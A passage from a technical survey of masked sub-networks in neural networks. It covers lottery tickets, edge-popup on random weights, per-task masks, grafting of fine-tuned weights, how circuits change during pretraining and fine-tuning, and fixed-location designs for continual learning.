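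For each task, Liu, Laux and colleagues learned a mask that preserved the network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring. Of the weights in at least one mask, 98.2% were in every mask and 1.45% were in only one. The figures were similar, at 96.8% and 1.58%, in a simpler game where an agent collected objects of one of four colours.

This overlap is well above chance. The masks in the simpler game kept about 87% of the weights, and four random masks of that size would have little more than half of their weights in common. But such large masks can easily include weights that a task does not need, and even in the underwater network pruning removed only 33% of the weights. Csordás and colleagues warn that too weak a penalty on the number of weights makes tasks seem to share more than they do. Liu, Laux and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the shared or the task-specific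 weights.

Most of the task-specific weights, 81% in the game and 85% in the underwater network, connect the task label to the first hidden layer. This follows almost automatically from the design of the input, although Liu, Laux and colleagues take it as evidence that the network uses the label to distinguish the tasks. During a search for a crab, the inputs for all other species are 0, so the weights from those inputs cannot affect the result. The penalty then removes them from the mask for crabs, whether or not the network has learned to use the label well.

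The underwater network had learned a rather poor strategy and performed about equally on every task. A network that behaves much the same way whatever its target requires few task-specific weights. The simpler game is a better test because the network had learned its tasks well. In that game, most sub-networks did best on their own colour.

The tasks of reaching a crab and reaching an octopus could still plausibly share many neurons and weights, because the vehicle uses the same sensors and controls for both. In the experiments by Csordás and colleagues, common inputs and outputs led tasks to share weights.

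## Sub-networks in networks that were never trained

Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights and still found sub-networks that handled one sub-task and not the other. The search fits the mask to examples of the task, so it can produce a sub-network that performs the task even though the weights never change.

Suppose an untrained network has two connections from its input x to its output, and their random weights happen to be 1 and −1. A mask trained on examples of copying a number will keep only the first connection, so the network outputs x. A mask trained on examples of reversing a number's sign will keep only the second, so the network outputs −x. The weights are the same in both cases, so everything the network has learned about the task is in the mask.

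### Learned masks on random weights

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) started from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large untrained network contains a small sub-network that could match the whole network if trained alone. To find one, Frankle and Carbin trained the whole network, removed the weights that ended up small, reset the others to their random starting values and trained those again.

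Zhou and colleagues skipped the second round of training and tested the masked network with its random weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing gives 10% accuracy, it scored nearly 40%. Their explanation is that masking is a form of training. The weights that end up small had often been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

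They then froze the random weights and trained a mask directly, learning the probability of keeping each weight. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The masks in the first results column keep weights that ended up large and did not change sign during ordinary training.

| Network | Mask taken from trained weights | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
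|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling multiplies all the remaining weights in a layer by the same number, which is 2 if the mask keeps half of the layer's weights. With rescaling, learning a mask worked as well on MNIST as training the weights did, and nearly as well in the deepest CIFAR-10 network.

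### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the approach to ImageNet. They suspected that drawing a new random mask at every step limited the earlier method, because a large network would almost never use the same sub-network twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, makes no random draws after the start:

1. Give every connection a random weight, which never changes, and a score, which does.
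2. In each layer, keep the k% of connections with the highest scores and run the network on a batch of images.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input I of each neuron.
4. Update the score s of every connection, including those currently left out, and return to step 2.

For a connection with weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

s ← s − α × (∂L/∂Iᵥ) × w × Zᵤ

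where Zᵤ is the activation of neuron u and α is the step size. Suppose w is −0.5, Zᵤ is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, which means that a lower input to v would reduce the loss. This connection supplies −1, so its score rises by 0.3α. If this keeps happening, the connection re-enters the sub-network.

The product in the update is a Taylor estimate of the connection's effect on the loss. Edge-popup therefore builds its mask by adding up these estimates over many batches, recalculating them as the sub-network changes.

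The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The random weights came either from a normal distribution or from a simpler scheme that gives all weights in a layer the same magnitude and each a random sign.

| Network | Method | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained weights | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Trained weights | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained weights | 69 million | 78.1% |
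| ResNet-50 | Mask, normal weights | 7.6 million | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask, random signs | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask, normal weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask, random signs | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

A sub-network of the random Wide ResNet-50 thus matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 while using slightly fewer weights. But edge-popup chose those weights from 69 million, and the sub-network was still 4.8 points less accurate than the trained Wide ResNet-50.

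There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights. Accuracy depended on how many masks were possible. On CIFAR-10, it was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. At 100%, there is only one possible mask and the output is random. When Ramanujan and colleagues made the network wider but kept the same number of weights in the sub-network, accuracy rose because those weights could be chosen from a larger set.

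### Why large random networks contain good sub-networks

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that every sufficiently large random network contains a sub-network that performs as well as a trained one. Researchers call this the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof, for fully connected ReLU networks. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the random network can be much smaller than the first proof required.

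The main idea can be seen with a single weight. Suppose a trained network multiplies its input by 0.37, and we have five random numbers to replace that weight:

0.83, −0.55, 0.31, −0.64, 0.19

The closest single random number to the target weight of 0.37 is 0.31, which is off by 0.06, while the sum 0.83 − 0.64 + 0.19 = 0.38 is off by only 0.01. Approximating any target weight to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε random numbers if only one of them can be used, but on the order of log(1/ε) if they can be added together, because each extra number doubles the number of possible sums.

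In a random network, the numbers to be summed come from a small hidden layer. Suppose hidden neuron i has an incoming weight uᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ. If uᵢ and the input x are both positive, the neuron adds uᵢvᵢx to the output. The mask keeps a set of neurons whose products uᵢvᵢ add up to roughly the target weight. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative, so a second group of neurons with negative incoming weights handles negative values of x. This construction needs two random layers for each layer of the target network.

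For a target network with width d and depth l, both proofs use a random network with depth 2l. Malach and colleagues needed a width on the order of d⁵l²/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors. Pensia and colleagues reduced this to the order of

d × log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where ε is the permitted error in the output and δ is the permitted chance of failure. They also proved that this is close to the best possible for two-layer networks, by counting masks. It takes about d² log₂(1/ε) bits to specify d² weights to a precision of ε, and a mask over n random weights can supply at most n bits. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) gives the same relationship in terms of total size, with m random weights being enough for a target with on the order of m/log₂(1/ε) weights.

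With high probability, a single random network contains approximations of every target network of the given size. It therefore contains both a sub-network that classifies cats and dogs accurately and one that gets every image wrong, so the presence of the accurate one does not mean that the random network was biased towards correct answers.

The masks in these proofs are chosen to imitate known target weights. Pensia and colleagues copied a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights this way, approximating each weight by a sum of numbers selected from about 21 random ones. The copy matched the original's accuracy of 97.19%, but finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 cores. The search can be much harder without a target to copy. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the best mask for every dataset,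 although edge-popup often finds a good one.

They also found that masks over whole neurons are weaker than masks over weights. In a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons from a large random network is about as powerful as training only the output weights. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single arbitrary ReLU neuron, because both leave the incoming weights of each hidden neuron unchanged. A neuron mask is therefore less able to learn a task by itself, although the proof does not cover deeper networks.

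### Transformers with random weights

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a transformer by applying the same random layer repeatedly, changing only the mask each time. They tested it on two translation datasets, IWSLT14 (German to English) and WMT14 (English to German), and measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

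| Transformer | IWSLT14 | WMT14 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Random, with pretrained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Random and twice as wide, with pretrained embeddings | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| All weights trained | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words at the input and output. In the second and third rows they came from trained translation models, so those networks were partly trained. Giving each layer its own random weights made no significant difference, as one would expect if the learning happens in the masks.

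Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory to transformers in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. They proved that a wide enough random attention layer contains a sub-network approximating any given attention layer with the same input size. An attention head compares two tokens by applying a query matrix to the first and a key matrix to the second, and only the product of these matrices affects the comparison. The mask therefore has to make the product of two random matrices approximate one target matrix, which is the same problem as approximating one target layer with two random layers. An attention layer already contains both matrices, so the proof does not need extra attention layers.

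In a small synthetic test, the error fell as 0.8 × exp(−0.06n), where n is the width inside the attention head, so 38 extra dimensions reduced it about tenfold. The proof for whole transformers leaves out the normalization layers that language models normally contain. However, Otsuka and colleagues ran edge-popup on random GPT-2 models. Multiplying the query and key weights by about 2.8, as the theory suggested, lowered the sub-networks' loss toward that of trained models.

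*Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such sub-networks as settled and focuses on how to find them. Its modified version of edge-popup finds them reliably, using about as much computation as ordinary training.

### One mask for each task

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used a network with random weights to learn many tasks in sequence. Training a network's weights on a new task often damages its performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Their method, SupSup, avoids this by keeping the random weights fixed and saving a new mask for each task.

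"Supermasks in Superposition" divided ImageNet into 100 tasks with ten categories each. Its method, SupSup, averaged 89.58% accuracy and needed 195 megabytes for all its masks. Training a separate network for every task gave 92.55% but took about 10,200 megabytes. With sparser masks, SupSup needed 65.5 megabytes and scored 86.37%. The random weights take up almost no storage because a computer can regenerate them from their random seed.

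SupSup can also work out which task an image belongs to:

1. Combine the k saved masks, giving each a share of 1/k.
2. Run the network with this blended mask and calculate the entropy of its output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers.
3. Calculate how quickly the entropy would fall if each mask's share grew.
4. Use the mask for which it would fall fastest.

SupSup worked with up to 2,500 tasks, each consisting of MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. After 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.91%, even though the network had to identify both the task and the digit. An earlier method, which limits how much the weights that matter for old tasks can change, scored 33.88% after ten tasks. SupSup's way of identifying tasks is less reliable on harder and more varied problems, because a network can produce very confident outputs with the wrong mask.

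All 2,500 tasks used the same random weights, so the weights can't contain anything specific to one task. Each mask still selects a task-specific sub-network by the usual test, because the network performs the task with only the weights the mask keeps.

### Training only the embeddings

Random weights can also produce useful behaviour without a mask. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings of their transformers. They removed nothing and left the layers in between with their random weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and width is how many numbers represent each token.

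| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | All layers trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in a transformer before training and only need a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. But the abilities might instead come from training the embeddings, just as they can come from choosing a mask. In modular addition, for example, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure that also appears in fully trained models and helps with the calculation.

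A memorization test suggests that the embeddings did not simply store the answers. Transformers were trained to memorize a third number arbitrarily assigned to each pair of numbers. One with random layers stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter and got 4.5% of the associations right, compared with 2.88 bits and 80.5% for a fully trained one. Embedding training is therefore poor at storing arbitrary facts, yet it solved new examples of modular addition, which makes it more plausible that the random layers supplied a useful part of the computation.

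The solutions used a few directions in the space of activations rather than small sub-networks. Each direction can involve many neurons, so a search for a small set of neurons could miss this kind of computation.

### Comparing pretrained and reset models

One can check how much of a task the mask itself has learned by repeating the search on the same network with random weights. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush applied this control to their method, subnetwork probing, using three versions of BERT, a 2018 language model. One was the pretrained model, one had random weights in all the layers above the word embeddings, and one had random embeddings as well. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing) and finding names of people, places and organisations. Cao, Sanh and Rush used hard-concrete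 gates on neurons and trained a small classifier at the output together with each mask.

| Task and method | Pretrained | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, learned mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, all weights trained | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Grammatical links, learned mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical links, all weights trained | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
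| Names, learned mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, all weights trained | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

The pretrained model scored 93.4 for parts of speech, but its layers can't be credited with the whole score, because a mask over random layers scored 87.5. That was slightly more than training all the weights from the same starting point. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the pretrained embeddings already contain much of the answer. The evidence that the layers contain knowledge is much stronger for grammatical links, where pretrained layers raised the mask's score by 32.6 points.

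A mask with fewer gates can learn less. In a further test on the pretrained model, Cao, Sanh and Rush used a single gate for each of 72 weight matrices, so the mask contained only 72 bits. Accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical links remained high, even though a mask this small can learn very little grammar. The output classifier was still trained, and its parameters do not count towards the 72 bits.

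In the pretrained model, the sub-networks were also concentrated in different layers, with the one for parts of speech lowest, the one for grammatical links higher, and the one for names highest. With random layers, the weights left after pruning were spread evenly across the layers. This suggests that pretraining had given the layers different functions, which would be hard to see from accuracy alone.

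A low score on a reset model shows only that this search found no good sub-network. One may still exist, and finer masks, wider networks, more task data or a better search could raise the score. The control therefore has to use the same kind of mask, the same data and an equally thorough search as the experiment on the trained model. The 2021 results for neuron masks in BERT cannot serve as the baseline for a study that masks individual weights, because masking weights gives far more freedom to fit the task.

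## What pretraining and fine-tuning add

Most networks that researchers study are pretrained, which adjusts all their weights on a large, general dataset, and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for one task. A sub-network found after fine-tuning may have already existed after pretraining, or fine-tuning may have strengthened or created it. Researchers can investigate this by searching a pretrained network for a sub-network that can do a task the network was not trained on.

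### Masks over pretrained weights

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, ran this test on image classifiers. They froze networks trained on ImageNet, then learned a separate mask for each new task, such as naming bird species or identifying the artist of a painting:

1. Give every weight a score of 0.01 and add a new output layer.
2. Keep each weight whose score is at least 0.005 and set the others to zero. At the start, this keeps every weight.
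3. Run a batch of images and compute the slope of the error with respect to each mask entry.
4. Update the scores and the output layer, and return to step 2.
5. When training ends, discard the scores and store the mask, which takes one bit per weight.

The slope in step 3 is the same product of weight, activation and gradient that edge-popup later used on random weights.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50. Places365 is a dataset of 1.8 million photographs of scenes such as beaches and bedrooms. The last column gives the share of the ImageNet network's weights that the mask removed.

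| Task | New output layer only | Mask, random weights | Mask, Places365 weights | Mask, ImageNet weights | All weights fine-tuned | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.0 | 33.8 | 71.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 12.2% |
| Cars | 52.8 | 22.2 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 15.7% |
| Flowers | 86.0 | 28.8 | 89.1 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 4.5% |
| Paintings | 55.6 | 35.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.6 | 30.5% |
| Sketches | 50.9 | 56.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 23.0% |

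Masks over the ImageNet weights scored 9 to 37 points higher than a new output layer alone, and came within about 1 to 4 points of fine-tuning every weight. In VGG-16, they did slightly better than fine-tuning on four of the five tasks. Mallya and colleagues think this is because a mask can change the network only in limited ways, which reduces overfitting.

These masks are very different from sparse circuits. They kept 70% to 96% of the weights, and nothing in the training rewarded removing any. Each mask works more like a coarse adjustment to the weights. For example, if a neuron has incoming weights of 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, removing the first and last makes it respond to a different pattern. The results show that removing weights in this way can turn general features into a good bird classifier, but they don't show that the network already contained one.

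Masks over random weights did much worse on every task, so pretraining clearly helped, but the size of the gap partly reflects the search method. On ImageNet, this method reached only 28.5% accuracy with a randomly weighted ResNet-50, while Ramanujan and colleagues later reached 68.6% with the same architecture, also using random weights.

The pretraining data also mattered. A mask over the ImageNet network classified scenes about as accurately as a network trained on scenes (54.8% and 54.6%), but a mask over the scene network reached 67.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. Mallya and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of ImageNet's categories.

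### Grafting fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, but the new skill may depend on only a few of the changes. To find these, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, a procedure they call grafting:

grafted weight = γ × fine-tuned weight + (1 − γ) × pretrained weight

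The mask entry γ is 1 for a weight copied from the fine-tuned model and 0 otherwise. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the grafted model uses 0.53 when γ is 1 and 0.50 when γ is 0. The mask therefore removes changes to weights rather than the weights themselves.

Panigrahi and colleagues started with a mask over the 0.001% of weights that had changed most, then adjusted it with 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the error on the task. The final masks covered fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of those in RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019. The table gives results for four of the 13 tasks. The last column shows the results of training only the selected weights, starting from their pretrained values. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for duplicate questions, which are scored by F1, a combination of precision and recall.

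| Task | All weights fine-tuned | Grafted | Only selected weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Topic of news articles | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Whether a text answers a question | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 |

Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafting recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, though three tasks reached only 93% or 94% with the smaller training sets. Grafting can also recover a smaller share of the improvement over guessing than of the accuracy. On the question-answering task, the grafted model's accuracy of 84.7% was 96% of the fine-tuned model's 88%, but guessing would score 50%. Grafting therefore recovered 34.7 of the 38 points above guessing, or 91%.

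The other 99.99% of the weight changes had a clearer effect on confidence. On tasks that compare two sentences, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 13.2 points after full fine-tuning and 3.6 after grafting. Full fine-tuning made the model overconfident in its wrong answers.

A graft works only inside the pretrained model, so its few thousand selected weights are not a sufficient sub-network for the skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed.

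How far a skill is localised also depends on the training method. The results above used stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser, sparse grafts performed well only if training had included a penalty on the total movement of the weights. This may be because AdamW rescales the step for each weight, which can move many weights that hardly affect the task.

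In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks together, the grafts for different tasks shared few weights, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. Combining the grafts of several tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks. Separate grafts can also limit forgetting. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three tasks in sequence, accuracy on the first task fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. When they instead trained only the weights in each new task's graft that no earlier graft had used, accuracy on the first task was still 86.5%.

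### Strengthening a circuit that already exists

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) gives direct evidence that fine-tuning can improve a circuit without replacing it. The task was entity tracking, which requires a model to keep track of facts such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than the original model.

Before and after fine-tuning, the same circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on the task and tracked the position of the correct entity. The original model's circuit outperformed the whole original model when run with the fine-tuned weights. The improvement came mainly from better handling of the position information.

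This result is compatible with grafting, because changing a few thousand weights could strengthen an existing circuit. Grafting identifies the weight changes that matter, while the entity-tracking study compares the parts of the model that perform the computation. Neither result shows that fine-tuning never builds new circuits. The original model could already track entities to some extent, and a skill that is absent before fine-tuning may develop differently. A model can also contain several circuits for one task, so fine-tuning may have added new ones even if the old one still works.

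### One circuit during pretraining

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the circuit for subject-verb agreement through pretraining. They used Pythia language models, whose weights are publicly available from many points in training. One model had 1 billion parameters, and the other ten had 410 million each and started from different random seeds.

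A model passed a test pair only if it preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512 of 143,000, every model passed less than 2% of the pairs because it always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the larger model passed 99.0% and the median smaller one 96.9%. Accuracy then changed little, ending slightly lower at 94.8% and 91.7%.

To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap G, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. For a set of neurons or an attention head, they calculated

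necessity = (G − G with the set at its average activation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the set's activations from the paired sentence) / (G − G on the paired sentence)

G always measures the gap for the verb that is correct in the first sentence, so it is normally negative on the paired sentence. This is sufficiency in the weaker sense, because the rest of the network keeps running.

They used RelP to rank the MLP neurons at the subject's position, and estimated how many of the top neurons were needed to reach 50% on both measures. The table shows this number for the larger model, along with the scores of two attention heads that carry the information to the verb. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

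| Training step | Neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Training thus concentrated the effect in a small part of the early set. However, the head that carried the neurons' signal changed from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13. The same neurons can act through a new head because any head in a later layer can use their output.

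The smaller models mostly followed the same pattern. In eight of the ten, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. In the other two, the number rose sharply when training became unstable, and the new sets contained almost none of the earlier neurons. The leading head changed in six of the ten models.

These counts cover only the neurons at the subject, so the whole circuit may not have shrunk as much. By the end of training, the head in layer 13 also took some information from the position of the preposition ("to"), which had contributed almost nothing early on. When Yao and colleagues required 70% instead of 50% on both measures, the neuron count for the larger model rose again at the last step.

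Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit by hand for the fully trained larger model. The circuit contains the head in layer 13, ten neurons at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. The ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. Three of the other eight push the model towards the correct verb, and five push it away.

Mean ablation of this circuit reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%, and its sufficiency was 83%. The circuit also worked on Wikipedia sentences, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowered its sufficiency to 42%. The circuit also leaves out a weaker second head and the first MLP block, which the model needs for much more than agreement.

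### Tuning located parts or random parts

Some methods for fine-tuning and for removing knowledge locate the parts of a model responsible for a task and train only those, to protect the model's other abilities. If circuits can change while behaviour stays the same, a circuit found before fine-tuning may be a poor guide to which weights to train.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this approach on Mistral-7B, with further experiments on LLaMA3-8B. The tasks included arithmetic, logic and predicting pronouns. In most experiments, the training also had to preserve the model's answers to OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

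They first fine-tuned all the weights and measured how far the circuits moved:

circuit distance = Σ |effect of an edge before tuning − its effect after tuning|

The distance is a sum over all edges, and patching measures each edge's effect. In Mistral-7B, distances were larger for attention components than for MLP components on most tasks. The attention and MLP distances were 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for completing a repeated sequence, and 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ for a set of factual questions. Circuits also changed on examples the model had answered perfectly before tuning.

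Chen and colleagues describe this as migration to new components, but the distance does not distinguish migration from strengthening. It would also be large if tuning doubled the effect of every edge in a circuit without changing the circuit's parts. The result therefore need not conflict with the entity-tracking study. Noise in the search could also contribute to the distance, since circuits from two random samples of the same data often differed considerably.

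One experiment compared training all of Mistral-7B's weights with training only 800 components located beforehand, or 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, training the located components worked better than training everything, but not noticeably better than training random ones. With 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy was 71% to 76% for located components and 72% to 75% for random ones. Training fewer components seems to have helped regardless of which ones were chosen.

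The experiment gives much less evidence about whether locating the components protects other abilities. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 24% to 27% with either selection, about what guessing among four options gives. If locating the components had protected this ability, accuracy should have been higher.

Other studies have reported large benefits from locating components first. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because those studies mostly examined factual knowledge, which depends more on the slower-changing MLP components. To test this, they trained the model to forget either biological facts or the skill of completing repeated sequences. The table shows the percentage error on the task the model was trained to forget and the percentage accuracy on OpenBookQA. Higher is better for both.

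| Parts trained | Biology: error | Biology: OpenBookQA | Sequences: error | Sequences: OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

As predicted, locating the parts helped more with biology than with sequences. But it beat random selection by only 2.0 and 1.6 points for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 points for sequences. With one task of each kind, these differences are weak support for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

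Another experiment supports the idea that the timing of the search matters. Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then went back to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The method is impractical because it requires the full fine-tuning it is meant to replace.

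### Predicting where a task will settle

In a follow-up, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later location from the original weights and a very short trial run. All three had also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so this is not an independent reply. The trial uses 1% of the training data for one pass, at 1% of the normal learning rate. If it changes the weights θ by Δθ, the predicted score of a component is

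C(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] × KΔθ

where C is the attribution patching score, S is the slope of that score with respect to the weights, and K is how many times further the full tuning is assumed to go. Suppose the score is C = w² for a single weight w, which the trial moves from 1 to 1.01. With K = 100, full tuning would move w to 2. The slope 2w rises from 2 to 4, so the predicted score is 1 + ½(2 + 4) × 1 = 4, which is correct.

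The prediction assumes that tuning continues in a straight line, so the formula approximates the attribution score at θ + KΔθ. One could also calculate that score directly.

The researchers tested the predictions on Mistral-7B in two ways. In the first, they trained only the top 20% of individual weights. In the second, they used LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, and gave larger corrections to the higher-scoring components. The table shows percentage accuracy on true-or-false logic problems and multiple-choice arithmetic.

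| Basis for selecting parts | Logic, top weights | Arithmetic, top weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Model after the trial | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted later model | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The predicted scores worked best, and most of the improvement on arithmetic came from the trial run alone. The full prediction had a larger advantage on harder arithmetic problems, which had up to seven digits or six steps. But selecting parts from the original model also beat random selection on arithmetic, by 12.0 points for individual weights and 7.1 with LoRA. So locating parts before tuning helped here, unlike in the earlier arithmetic experiment, which used a different search method and had to preserve a second task.

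The comparison with full tuning is less informative, because the training settings were probably poorly suited to full tuning. Training all the weights gave 15.7% accuracy on arithmetic, barely above the 14% or so expected from guessing among seven options.

Chen and colleagues also checked the predictions against fully fine-tuned models on four other tasks, including indirect object identification. The original model's top 50 components included 18% to 26% of the fine-tuned model's top 50, and the predicted top 50 included 28% to 36%. The low overlap between the original and fine-tuned models is more direct evidence than circuit distance that the most important components change during tuning. The method still misses about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's top 50, but the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so errors further down the list may matter little.

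The method may raise accuracy largely by finding weights that the new task can easily train, whether or not they belong to the eventual circuit. The rankings made right after the trial run overlapped with the fine-tuned model's by only 18% to 22%, no better than the original rankings, yet selecting components by them greatly improved arithmetic. This comparison is only suggestive, because the overlap and the accuracy come from different tasks. Even for the highest-ranked components, the original score was at least ten times smaller than the term that depends on the trial.

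The tests also used information that would not be available in practice. The researchers chose the range of K for each task by comparing predictions with those of the fully fine-tuned model. The best range was about 10 to 80 for tasks the model could not yet do and 0 to 10 for tasks it already did well. The exact value within a range changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. They also trained a small predictor to choose K before tuning, but its training data again came from comparisons with fully fine-tuned models. A stricter test would fix K in advance for tasks on which nobody had yet fine-tuned the model.

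## Assigning each task a fixed place in the network

In a fixed-location design, the designer assigns parts of the network to tasks before training starts, by position or at random, rather than predicting where the network will learn each task. Each task can have its own module or its own random mask over a shared set of neurons. Gradient routing, a newer approach, keeps the whole network active but limits which weights each training example can change.

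Some researchers use these designs so that a network can learn many tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Others use them so that they can later remove a capability, such as knowledge of virology, by deleting the part of the network that contains it.

### Separate modules and random masks

*Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) compared separate modules with random masks. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and learned 100 tasks in sequence, using shuffled MNIST digits as in SupSup's tests. It could learn any one task with 98.5% accuracy, but its average accuracy after learning all 100 was 19.1%.

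The modular version split the network into five modules with the same total number of weights. Each module handled 20 of the tasks while the other four were off. The version with random masks, called context-dependent gating, picked a random 20% of the hidden neurons for each task and multiplied the activations of the rest by zero, both in training and in testing.

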